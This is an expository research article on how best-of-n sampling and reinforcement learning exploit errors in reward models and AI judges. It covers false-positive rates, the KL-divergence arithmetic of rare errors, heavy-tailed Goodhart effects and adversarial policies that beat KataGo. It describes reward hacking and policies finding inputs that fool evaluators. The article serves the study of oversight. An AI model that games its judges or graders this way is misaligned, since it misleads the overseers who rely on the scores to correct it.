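# Selection Pressure and Evaluator Capability in Best-of-n Sampling and Reinforcement Learning

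## Policies, evaluators and the question of equal capability

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are two ways to make a language model's outputs score better with an evaluator. In both, one system writes the outputs and another scores them. Researchers call the writer the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever picks an action in a given situation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the prompt as the situation, the response as the action, and the policy as the probability the model gives to each possible response. The base policy is the model before any selection or training against the evaluator.

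The evaluator is whatever produces the score. Often it is a reward model, a network that outputs a single number and is trained on comparisons in which people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training fits the scores r so that the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), which means that only differences between scores are meaningful. The alternative is a judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the prompt, the response and a question. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asks the judges whether a solution's final answer is correct, Yes or No, and computes the reward from the weight they put on Yes over No.

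Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. With n = 1 there is no selection, and every increase in n favours high scorers more strongly. Reinforcement learning samples responses, scores them, adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable, and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. GRPO, a variant common in recent experiments, reinforces the answers that score above the average of a group sampled for the same prompt. The selection pressure of either method is how strongly it favours high-scoring outputs over what the base policy would have produced. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of outputs has moved, in bits or nats.

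Neither best-of-n sampling nor reinforcement learning has direct access to quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the two methods using terms that later work has largely kept. The proxy reward is the score the evaluator gives, and the gold reward is the score the experiment treats as the truth. A proxy can be far off in absolute terms without doing harm, provided it ranks outputs correctly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a proxy misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking.

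The most important failure here is the false positive, a bad output that the evaluator accepts or scores highly. Wang gives an example from a school word problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The task is to find how many they drew altogether. The policy correctly works out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then adds 5 + 8 + 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. A judge with nearly five times the policy's parameters accepted the solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1. The only error is in the final addition, and the solution contains no gibberish or appeal to the judge.

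The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses it to split a judge's overall acceptance rate into parts:

acceptance = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (false-positive rate)

Suppose a policy is right 60 percent of the time, and a judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate is 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68. Suppose training then raises acceptance to 0.84, while accuracy stays at 60 percent and the judge still accepts 80 percent of right answers. The false-positive rate must have risen from 50 to 90 percent, so the 16-point gain comes entirely from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

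Exploitation is a rise in proxy reward that comes from the evaluator's errors rather than from better outputs. Many authors call it reward hacking, though some reserve that phrase for cases where the true reward falls. Overoptimization is narrower. It begins where further optimization of the proxy reward lowers the gold reward, usually after a period when both rose. The invented example above shows exploitation without overoptimization, because nothing got worse. A policy can also improve and exploit its evaluator at the same time, with the gold reward rising more slowly than the proxy.

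### Judging what people would approve of on reflection

A developer worried about false positives in arithmetic can check the answers, but language models now also supply rewards for questions that have no answer key. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turn a constitution (a document of general principles) into a reward model made of weighted rubric items, and estimate the initial weights from another model's feedback. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained in moral argumentation by reinforcement learning on 156 dilemmas from literature, with its own judgments as the reward.

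More ambitious proposals would require the evaluator to estimate what people would approve of if they knew more and had thought for longer, which nobody has ever observed. The idea predates the models that might carry it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, as outlined on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, would have a very advanced AI do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and understood themselves perfectly. The AI would follow these wishes to whatever extent most people would then want the same things. "A proposal for importing society's values", which the alignment researcher Jan Leike published on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in March 2023, has the subtitle "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language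 models".

Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent is an early and more modest relative. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents* he imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the ratings are hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. Christiano sketches a version for a system that can assign a probability to any sentence. The designer asks the system how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The program does this for every action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. This is best-of-n sampling with a forecast of considered approval as the score, except that the program evaluates every action instead of a random sample of n.

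Such a score can be wrong in two ways. The system may predict Hugh's verdict incorrectly, or it may correctly predict a verdict that is itself mistaken because a few hours were not enough. Optimizing against the score rewards both kinds of error. Christiano wrote that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent that maximizes Hugh's approval might find and take those actions.

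### The case for an equally capable judge

Christiano also gave reasons to think the difficulty is manageable, and together they make the best case for a judge that is only as capable as the policy. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he argues that to evaluate an AI's action well enough to guide it, he would need to know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more". Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. An evaluator as capable as the AI can judge the choice without knowing where the diamond is. It only needs to work out which box is the better choice given the AI's evidence, and to think about it for at least as long as the AI did.

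Even when the judge and the policy are equally capable, the judge has some advantages. Christiano's hypothetical Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than would be practical if he had to make it himself, examine it in much finer detail, and use computers, assistants and hindsight. A language model acting as judge reads a finished output rather than composing one, and it can reason for as long as the developer will pay for. If it knows what the policy knows, it could have devised any trick the policy could, and so ought to recognise it. On this view, the remaining mistakes are honest errors that neither system can recognise, and there is no reason for them to concentrate in the judge's blind spots. Christiano also expected approval-direction to fail gracefully. He thought that if Hugh grew apathetic and rated actions only superficially, the resulting agent would behave lackadaisically rather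 than aggressively pursue a flawed version of Hugh's values.

The assumption that a policy must know a trick to use it is weak, because an output can also get past the evaluator when the evaluator happens to misjudge it. The selection procedure then keeps that output based on its score alone, whatever the reason the score is high. Christiano's remedy for maximizers that search for such errors was to make the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. That changes how the agent thinks, whereas best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning select from outside the agent.

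Alex Turner puts the opposing view most bluntly in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He considers an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a simulated smart person expects from its plan. He argues that such an agent has an incentive to find inputs that make the simulated person overestimate the number of diamonds. He is 95 percent confident that such inputs will exist, "because the input-space is exponentially large, the adversaries superintelligent", and real evaluations are not crisp. Best-of-n sampling from an ordinary language model also has an enormous input space but no superintelligent adversary, so Turner's argument does not settle the case of equal capability either. How far selection alone can exploit an evaluator's errors, without an agent trying to find them, is a quantitative question.

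Some recent work indirectly supports the hopeful view by treating the capability gap as what matters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between players of mismatched capability. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that exploitation of an AI judge "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Wang calls this view the gap account and contrasts it with a judge account, on which the judge's own quality determines how fast and how far exploitation goes. Closing the gap should remove much of the problem on the gap account, whereas on the judge account a mediocre policy will still exploit an equally mediocre judge.

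### Three senses of "equally capable"

Testing this requires a definition of "as capable as the policy", and the literature contains at least three. The judge could have as many parameters as the policy, be as good at solving the task itself, or be as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wang reports figures relevant to all three for judges paired with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which solved 0.61 of a held-out set of school mathematics problems before training. Judging accuracy here is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect judgment gives 1.

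| Judge | Parameters, relative to the policy | Share of problems the judge solves | Judging accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.39 | 0.585 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.0 | 0.605 | 0.677 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1 | not measured | 0.697 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.0 | not measured | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | not measured | 0.873 |

The Qwen2.5-1.5B judge matches the policy almost exactly in size and in solving. Yet it ranks a right solution above a wrong one only about two times in three. The two judges with 3 billion parameters are practically the same size and differ by 0.11 in AUC, a larger difference than the one between the 3B and 7B Qwen judges. (The small advantage of the 0.6B judge over the 1.5B judge may be noise, since Wang computed no interval for it.)

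Equality at judging is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires testing the policy as a judge too. Wang's measure of the capability gap instead uses the policy's solving accuracy, which it subtracts from the judge's AUC, with both on a log-odds scale. A gap of zero on that measure is not equality in any ordinary sense, because an AUC of 0.61 is not much better than chance, while a model that solves 61% of a set of open-ended problems is doing far better than chance.

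Zhou uses one model as both policy and judge, and even then the three senses of equal capability do not coincide. As policy, the 4-billion-parameter model has to answer in a terse format that suppresses reasoning, and it gets about 21 percent of problems right. As judge, when it solves the problems itself, it errs on only about 7 percent of those the policy got wrong. But it does not reliably use that ability when it is shown an answer. When told to recompute the solution and then give a verdict, it accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. When made to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted about 1 percent. A judge can evidently have the knowledge to expose an error and still accept it, which is a problem for any argument that infers equal discernment from equal knowledge.

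Equality between policy and judge can also end during training. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment solves about 67 percent of the validation problems. The policy begins reinforcement learning slightly below that level and quickly overtakes it. Anyone who describes the two as equal therefore has to specify the point in training.

### Measuring errors without an answer key

Nobody can look up what Hugh would have said after long reflection, so a judge's false positives about it can't be counted. Experimenters instead use substitutes such as mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a reference. In their main comparisons, Kenton and colleagues keep these reference answers out of training and use them only to measure the judge's errors. They point out that if such labels existed in the cases that matter, one would train on them directly and not need the judge.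 Their examples of tasks without labels include "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs".

The other substitute is an artificial gold reward. Experimenters treat a large reward model's scores as the truth, use it to label data, and train smaller proxies on the labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Because the gold model can score any text, not just answers to arithmetic problems, experimenters can plot smooth curves of proxy and gold reward against the amount of optimization.

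Both substitutes have weaknesses. In the artificial setup the gold model is correct by definition, so any trick that would fool both it and the proxy counts as real quality. In mathematics the labels are closer to the truth but still imperfect. Of 300 answers that the judge accepted but Wang's automatic marking counted as wrong, a closer reading traced 5.7 percent to errors in the marking program. Mathematics is probably also easier to judge, because the judge can always redo the calculation. It is less clear what the equivalent check would be when the question is whether people would endorse a policy on euthanasia after a year's thought. Evidence from either substitute applies to reflective approval only to the extent that the mechanism of exploitation does not depend on the subject matter.

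One of the two disputed claims is that exploitation grows with selection pressure even when the judge is as capable as the policy. On this view, equal capability may leave fewer errors to exploit, but selection will still find those that remain. Experiments would count heavily against this claim if they showed that, as selection pressure rose, an equally capable judge's false-positive rate stayed constant and the gold reward kept pace with the proxy reward.

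Someone who fully accepts the first claim can still reply that real optimization is too weak for any of this to matter much. Developers choose among a limited number of samples, stop training at some point, and commonly penalize departure from a reference model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy free to drift may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Whether these limits are enough depends on how much optimization pressure it takes to do damage and whether anyone would notice in time. A developer with an answer key can track accuracy and keep the best checkpoint. Kenton and colleagues observe that without one, the developer cannot easily do this and has to rely on training to settle on a good result by itself.

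## How selection finds rare evaluation errors

There is reason to expect exploitation even with a capable evaluator, because the evaluator has to score every bad candidate below the best good one. If even one bad candidate scores higher, a bad output wins.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some bad outputs score higher than any good output the policy is likely to produce.
2. The base policy occasionally produces such outputs.
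3. Selection depends on the score alone, so an overrated output wins just as a truly good one would.
4. A judge's capability describes its average performance on ordinary outputs, and errors this rare hardly affect an average.

If all four conditions hold, strong enough selection will return a bad output nearly every time. Evidence that the judge is as capable as the policy does little to rule this out, because it describes the judge's average performance, and selection finds the cases where the judge does worst.

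"One mistake" here means overrating a bad output by enough that it outscores every good one. Underrating a good output usually does little harm, because another good candidate takes its place. Slightly overrating a bad output is also harmless if a good one still scores higher.

Alex Turner made a version of this argument in a 2022 essay on agents that exploit adversarial inputs to a grader, which in some of his examples is a simulated human. He connected it to the optimizer's curse from decision analysis: anyone who picks the highest-rated of n options tends to pick one whose rating is too high, and the tendency grows with n. Turner also suspected that a human-level grader would not withstand a human-level actor who knew how the grading worked and wanted only a high grade, since an honest plan would not be that actor's best move. Checking work may usually be easier than doing it, but that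 is much less reassuring when someone has designed the work to get past the checker.

Turner was writing about agents that are motivated by the grade, and he explicitly excluded the use of a grader to train a network. He proposes that a well-designed agent needs no robust grader. Best-of-n sampling involves no motive to get a high grade, so an error has to turn up by chance.

### A one-in-10,000 error

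Suppose that one output in 10,000 from the base policy is bad and outscores every good output. Best-of-n sampling returns a bad output of this kind whenever at least one is among the n draws, which has probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

Suppose an evaluator makes a particular error on 0.01 percent of the base policy's outputs. With the same evaluator, the chance that at least one of n random outputs triggers this error rises from 0.16 percent at n = 16 to 9.5 percent at n = 1,000. It reaches 99.8 percent at n = 60,000, the largest n that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tried.

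An ordinary test of the evaluator could miss the problem. If the error occurs in 1 of every 10,000 outputs and a developer checks 10,000 random outputs by hand, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains it. If the rate were 3 in 10,000, the test would still find no errors about one time in twenty, and best-of-1,000 would return a bad output 26 percent of the time. The test is also small compared with the number of outputs the evaluator must score during selection, since best-of-1,000 requires 10,000 scores for just ten prompts.

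### Selection in nats and bits

The number of samples measures selection pressure only for best-of-n, whereas KL divergence applies to any method. For each output y, it compares the probability under the optimized policy, π(y), with the probability under the base policy, π₀(y). It then averages the logarithm of the ratio over the optimized policy's outputs:

KL = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this quantity as a measure of how much optimization a method has done.

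The simplest case is a procedure that draws outputs until one passes a threshold, then keeps it. If a share w of the base policy's outputs pass, each of them becomes 1/w times as probable as before, and the rest drop to zero probability. Because the ratio is 1/w for every output the procedure can return, the KL divergence is ln(1/w) nats, or log₂(1/w) bits. Restricting the policy to the top half of its outputs therefore gives a divergence of one bit, and restricting it to the top 1 in 1,024 gives ten. Each additional bit halves the share of outputs that pass and doubles the expected number of draws, which is 1/w.

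Best-of-n has no fixed threshold, so the calculation takes a little longer. Replace each output's score with its rank u, the share of the base policy's outputs that score lower. If there are no ties and no single output has an appreciable probability, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent draws falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average of

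ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) ln u

over the winning draws. The average of ln u over those draws is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL divergence in nats | In bits | Chance of returning the 1-in-10,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 63.2% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 99.8% |

Because the scale is logarithmic, small differences in nats can have large effects. Increasing from 5.9 to 10.0 nats makes this error nearly certain instead of occasional.

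*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had long quoted it as exact. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so its KL divergence from the original model never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

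The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely single output is far below 1. Long answers easily meet this condition. If each of a response's 100 tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time) had probability one half, the whole response would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Short factual answers may not meet the condition. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

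Another of their examples is close to the rare-error case. A model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has probability 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The true KL divergence levels off at small n, because best-of-n is already returning the best of the four common outputs. It rises again at n of around 10,000, when sampling begins to produce the rare one. The table above instead treats the error as a large class of differently worded outputs, each of negligible probability, so that the formula applies.

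### How far selection can raise a rare output

Best-of-n returns one of the n outputs it draws. An output with probability p has at most an np chance of appearing among them, so best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n. The same limit applies to any class of outputs, including all bad outputs that the evaluator overrates.

The exact distribution that Beirami and colleagues derive gives the same result. Let F be the probability that a base-policy output scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. If no other output ties with y, F − F⁻ is y's base probability. Since F and F⁻ lie between 0 and 1, Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ is at most n times that probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same cap as a limiting case of its bounds on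 a family of divergences that includes KL. In that limit, the divergence depends only on the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and the bound is ln n.

Best-of-n sampling can multiply an error's probability by at most n, however bad the evaluator is. Under best-of-16, an error with a base probability of one in a million can therefore appear in at most one in 62,500 outputs on average, even if the evaluator always gives it the highest score. A small n protects developers against errors that are rare enough, but it is hard to know whether an error is that rare.

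A different bound applies to every method, including training. Suppose a class of errors has probability p under the base policy and q under the optimized one. The total KL divergence then has a part that comes from the change in how often the error appears, a part from changes among the erroneous outputs, and a part from changes among all the others. Neither of the last two parts can be negative, so

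KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

A policy meets the bound exactly if it makes the error more common and leaves the relative proportions within each group alone.

By this formula, raising the probability of an error from one in a million to one half takes a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats. Best-of-n needs about 693,000 samples to do this, and its KL divergence is then 12.4 nats, twice the minimum. Nearly all of the excess comes from the half of cases in which no sample contains the error. Best-of-n then returns the highest-scoring of 693,000 error-free outputs, which also moves it far from the base policy but doesn't make the error more common.

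| Base probability of the error | Least KL to raise it to one half | n at which best-of-n does so | KL of best-of-n at that n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 nats | 6,931 | 7.8 nats |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 nats | 693,000 | 12.4 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 nats | 693 million | 19.4 nats |

The table also gives a rough idea of how much a better evaluator might help. Suppose an improved judge overrates only a tenth as many outputs, reducing the error rate from one in a million to one in ten million. Best-of-n would then need ten times as many samples for even odds of finding an error, but the minimum KL divergence would rise by only about 1.2 nats. A method that concentrates on the error may therefore need to move only slightly further from the original distribution to overcome the improvement.

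### Why training has no cap like n

Best-of-n draws every sample from the base policy, whereas each reinforcement learning update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, so increases in an output's probability multiply. If each update doubles the probability of an overrated kind of output, twenty updates raise it by a factor of about a million, as long as the probability remains small. Training must sample an output of that kind before it can reinforce it, but each update after that makes further samples more likely.

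*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that, without a penalty for departing from the starting policy, the KL divergence of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Best-of-n would need about ten trillion draws to find an output whose base probability is e⁻³⁰, so such outputs are effectively out of its reach. A trained policy can come to produce them through a series of small changes, each starting from something it already does fairly often.

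A KL penalty does not introduce a cap like n either. Liu and colleagues describe the standard objective as the expected score minus a weight β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). With β = 0.1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an output's odds against another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. How much the probability of a wrongly scored output can rise therefore depends on both the size of the evaluator's mistake and the penalty.

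A KL budget still limits how often a policy can produce a rare error, because the bound on rare events applies to any policy, but the limit is loose. A policy that stays within one nat of the base policy could in principle raise the probability of a one-in-a-million error to nearly one in ten. KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much exploitation has taken place. Best-of-1,000 uses 5.9 nats and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million error to at most 0.1 percent, while a policy that used the same 5.9 nats only to make the error more likely could raise it to 48 percent.

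*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with only a small increase in KL divergence. The paper therefore advises against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between different methods, although it gives clean trends within any single method.

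Experimenters usually report the KL divergence as a mean over prompts, which can hide a large divergence on a few of them. For example, the mean is 0.1 nats if a policy matches the base policy exactly on 99 prompts in 100 and diverges from it by 10 nats on the remaining one. On that prompt, 10 nats would be enough to raise the probability of an error from one in a million to about 76 percent.

### Strong average play and findable failures in Go

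The arithmetic applies only if a highly capable system has errors of the right kind. Some of the clearest evidence that such a system can have them comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, at the time the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary through repeated play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training took less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

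The adversary plays Go poorly, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Part of KataGo's network is an evaluator that estimates its chance of winning from the current position. For most of a typical lost game, this estimate was above 99 percent, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it unaided to beat a top-ranked bot more than 90 percent of the time.

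Letting KataGo search more reduced the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won most games. KataGo's search looks ahead from the current position, and the number of positions it visits per move measures how much it searches. The adversary won over 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting Wang and colleagues judged already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games.

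This result matters for the question of equal capability mainly because the loser was by far the more capable player. It lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat, so high average ability is not enough to prevent exploitation. The result shows that such vulnerabilities can exist, but Wang and colleagues note that it does not establish how common they are. Go programs could be unusually fragile.

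Repairing individual errors did not help much either. The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary used 0.13 percent as much training compute as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule and ran the attack again, the attack produced the ring strategy.

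Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more thorough defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training, which let it defend well against the original adversary. But newly trained adversaries beat the strongest version from the end of 2023. One of them used an entirely different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits after training with 6 percent as much compute as its victim.

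Tseng and colleagues then alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to beat the adversary. The final program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's compute, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 visits. A third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the vulnerability. That program lost 78 percent of its games to an adapted version of the original attack.

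Defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding a new one, and in the arms race the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence. The adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. Another adversary won 42 percent even at 65,536 visits, but training it took 26 percent of the program's compute. These figures give some support to the argument that a good evaluator raises the compute needed for exploitation without making it impossible.

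Whether the analogy to language models is fair depends on which differences between a game and an evaluator matter most, but Go should be easier to defend in several respects. A player has a limited set of legal moves, while an evaluator has to handle any text. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, so its training exposed it to opponents trying to win. Its average play is further above human level than most language models' judgment. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder still in open-ended domains.

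Other differences make Go a poor guide to best-of-n. The adversary could steer KataGo over hundreds of moves towards a position KataGo misjudged, while a judge usually scores one finished output that cannot react to the judge. The adversary also learned from a very large number of games against KataGo, which is much closer to reinforcement learning against a fixed evaluator than to choosing among 16 samples. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. In this respect, those years of ordinary play are like sampling from a base policy. The Go result is strong evidence that a very capable system can contain serious errors and that training can find them, but it gives little reason to think that a modest number of random samples would.

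### When the argument fails

The argument fails if no bad output outscores the good ones. For example, a correct formal proof checker never scores an invalid proof above a valid one, no matter how many candidates are sampled. The argument also fails for an imperfect evaluator if the base policy produces good outputs often enough that score higher than any bad output the evaluator overrates.

Suppose again that one output in 10,000 is an overrated bad one, but that one in 1,000 is a good output with a still higher score. Best-of-n then returns the error only if it draws at least one error and none of these better outputs. This probability peaks at about 3.5 percent near n = 950 and falls to 0.003 percent by n = 10,000, so past the peak, more selection makes this evaluator safer. If the better outputs are instead ten times rarer than the error, at one in 100,000, the probability reaches 72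 percent at n of about 24,000 before falling. The outcome depends on which outputs get the very highest scores, which the evaluator's average accuracy does not measure.

Ties also weaken the argument. A judge that can only accept or reject gives all accepted outputs the same score, so an error cannot rank above the good outputs that also pass. In the earlier numerical example, before training, the policy is right 60 percent of the time and the judge accepts half of the wrong answers. If best-of-n picks at random among the accepted answers, its accuracy levels off at 0.48/0.68, or about 71 percent, as n grows. Selection with this judge improves the results at every n, and the KL divergence never exceeds about 0.4 nats. Training can still shift the policy towards the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Judges that return a finely graded score, or whose confidence serves as the reward, rarely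 produce ties, so an error can score higher than the good outputs.

The argument also fails if the errors have zero probability under the search. This is rare in language models, which give every possible next token some probability unless the developer cuts off the least likely ones. But a nonzero probability can still be too small to matter. Under best-of-1,000, an error with a base probability of one in a trillion appears in at most one in a billion selected outputs. For best-of-n, the argument therefore holds only if n times the error's probability is not negligible, which is a much stronger premise than that adversarial inputs exist.

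The worked example is also pessimistic because it assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. Suppose instead that errors occur on only one prompt in 100, where they make up 1 percent of outputs. The average rate is still one in 10,000, but best-of-1,000 returns an error on about 1 percent of prompts instead of 9.5 percent, because the other 99 percent of prompts have no errors to find. For a given average rate, best-of-n returns errors most often when they are spread evenly across prompts. A developer who knows only the average can therefore calculate the worst case, but the true figure could be much lower.

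## Best-of-n sampling and the tails of the score distribution

Whether more samples help or harm depends on whether good or bad outputs reach the highest scores more often. Both kinds become rarer as scores rise. If bad outputs become rarer more slowly, the top-scoring sample will usually be bad once n is large enough, even if the evaluator scores bad outputs lower on average. With a large n, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the upper tails of the two score distributions, the sparsely populated ends where the highest scores lie.

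### Normally distributed errors

Suppose an evaluator's score is an output's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected winning score is 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Because true value and error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of this, or about 2.3.

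The evaluator overrates the winner by a wide margin, but an output with a true value of 2.3 is still better than about 99 percent of what the base policy produces. At n = 1,000,000, the expected winning score is 6.9 and the expected true value is 3.4. Exploitation grows steadily with n because half of every gain in proxy reward is error. There is no overoptimization, however, because the gold reward never falls.

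A noisier evaluator reduces the share of the winning score that is true value. That share equals the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the score, so it falls to one tenth if the error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. Best-of-1,000 then gives an expected score of about 10.2, of which only 1.0 is true value. This evaluator is very inefficient, but more samples still improve the result.

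*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect regressional Goodhart. It is one of four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish behind Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimize for it. Regressional Goodhart arises whenever a proxy and a goal are imperfectly correlated, and *Embedded Agency* considers it the easiest of the four to beat ("just use Bayes!"). In the equal-variance example, a Bayesian would halve every score to estimate the true value. This corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change which output wins, because the scores stay in the same order.

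### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become improbable. If the true value v and the error e are independent standard normal variables, their joint probability density is proportional to exp(−(v² + e²)/2). A score of 10 could come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. The even split is exp(25), or about 70 billion, times as likely. A very high score is therefore good evidence of a high true value.

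When an evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, a score becomes less informative about the output's quality as it rises. For example, if an error of 10 is uncommon but a true quality of 10 is much rarer, an output that scores 10 is most likely an ordinary one that the evaluator has badly misjudged.

The table compares two evaluators whose errors both have variance 3, when the true value has variance 1. Each evaluator's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the true value. One evaluator's errors are normally distributed. The other's follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the probability of an error greater than x falls only as 1/x³ for large x.

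| n | Expected true value of the winner, normal errors | Expected true value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | less than 0.1 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's true value peaks at about 0.9 near n = 20 and then falls back towards the average. At n = 10 the two evaluators are practically indistinguishable.

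Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a closely related procedure that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy enough relative to the true value's, the average true value of accepted outputs returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead light enough and true values have no upper limit, this average grows without bound.

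*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-n when true values have a maximum. With normal errors, the winner's quality approaches that maximum as n grows. Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, are a middle case in which quality levels off between the average and the maximum. With heavier tails, quality eventually returns to the average.

Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 512 and six levels of correlation between score and true quality. When the score's errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell at all six levels. A stronger correlation delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality kept rising up to n = 512. The theory predicts an eventual decline there too, but at values of n larger than those simulated.

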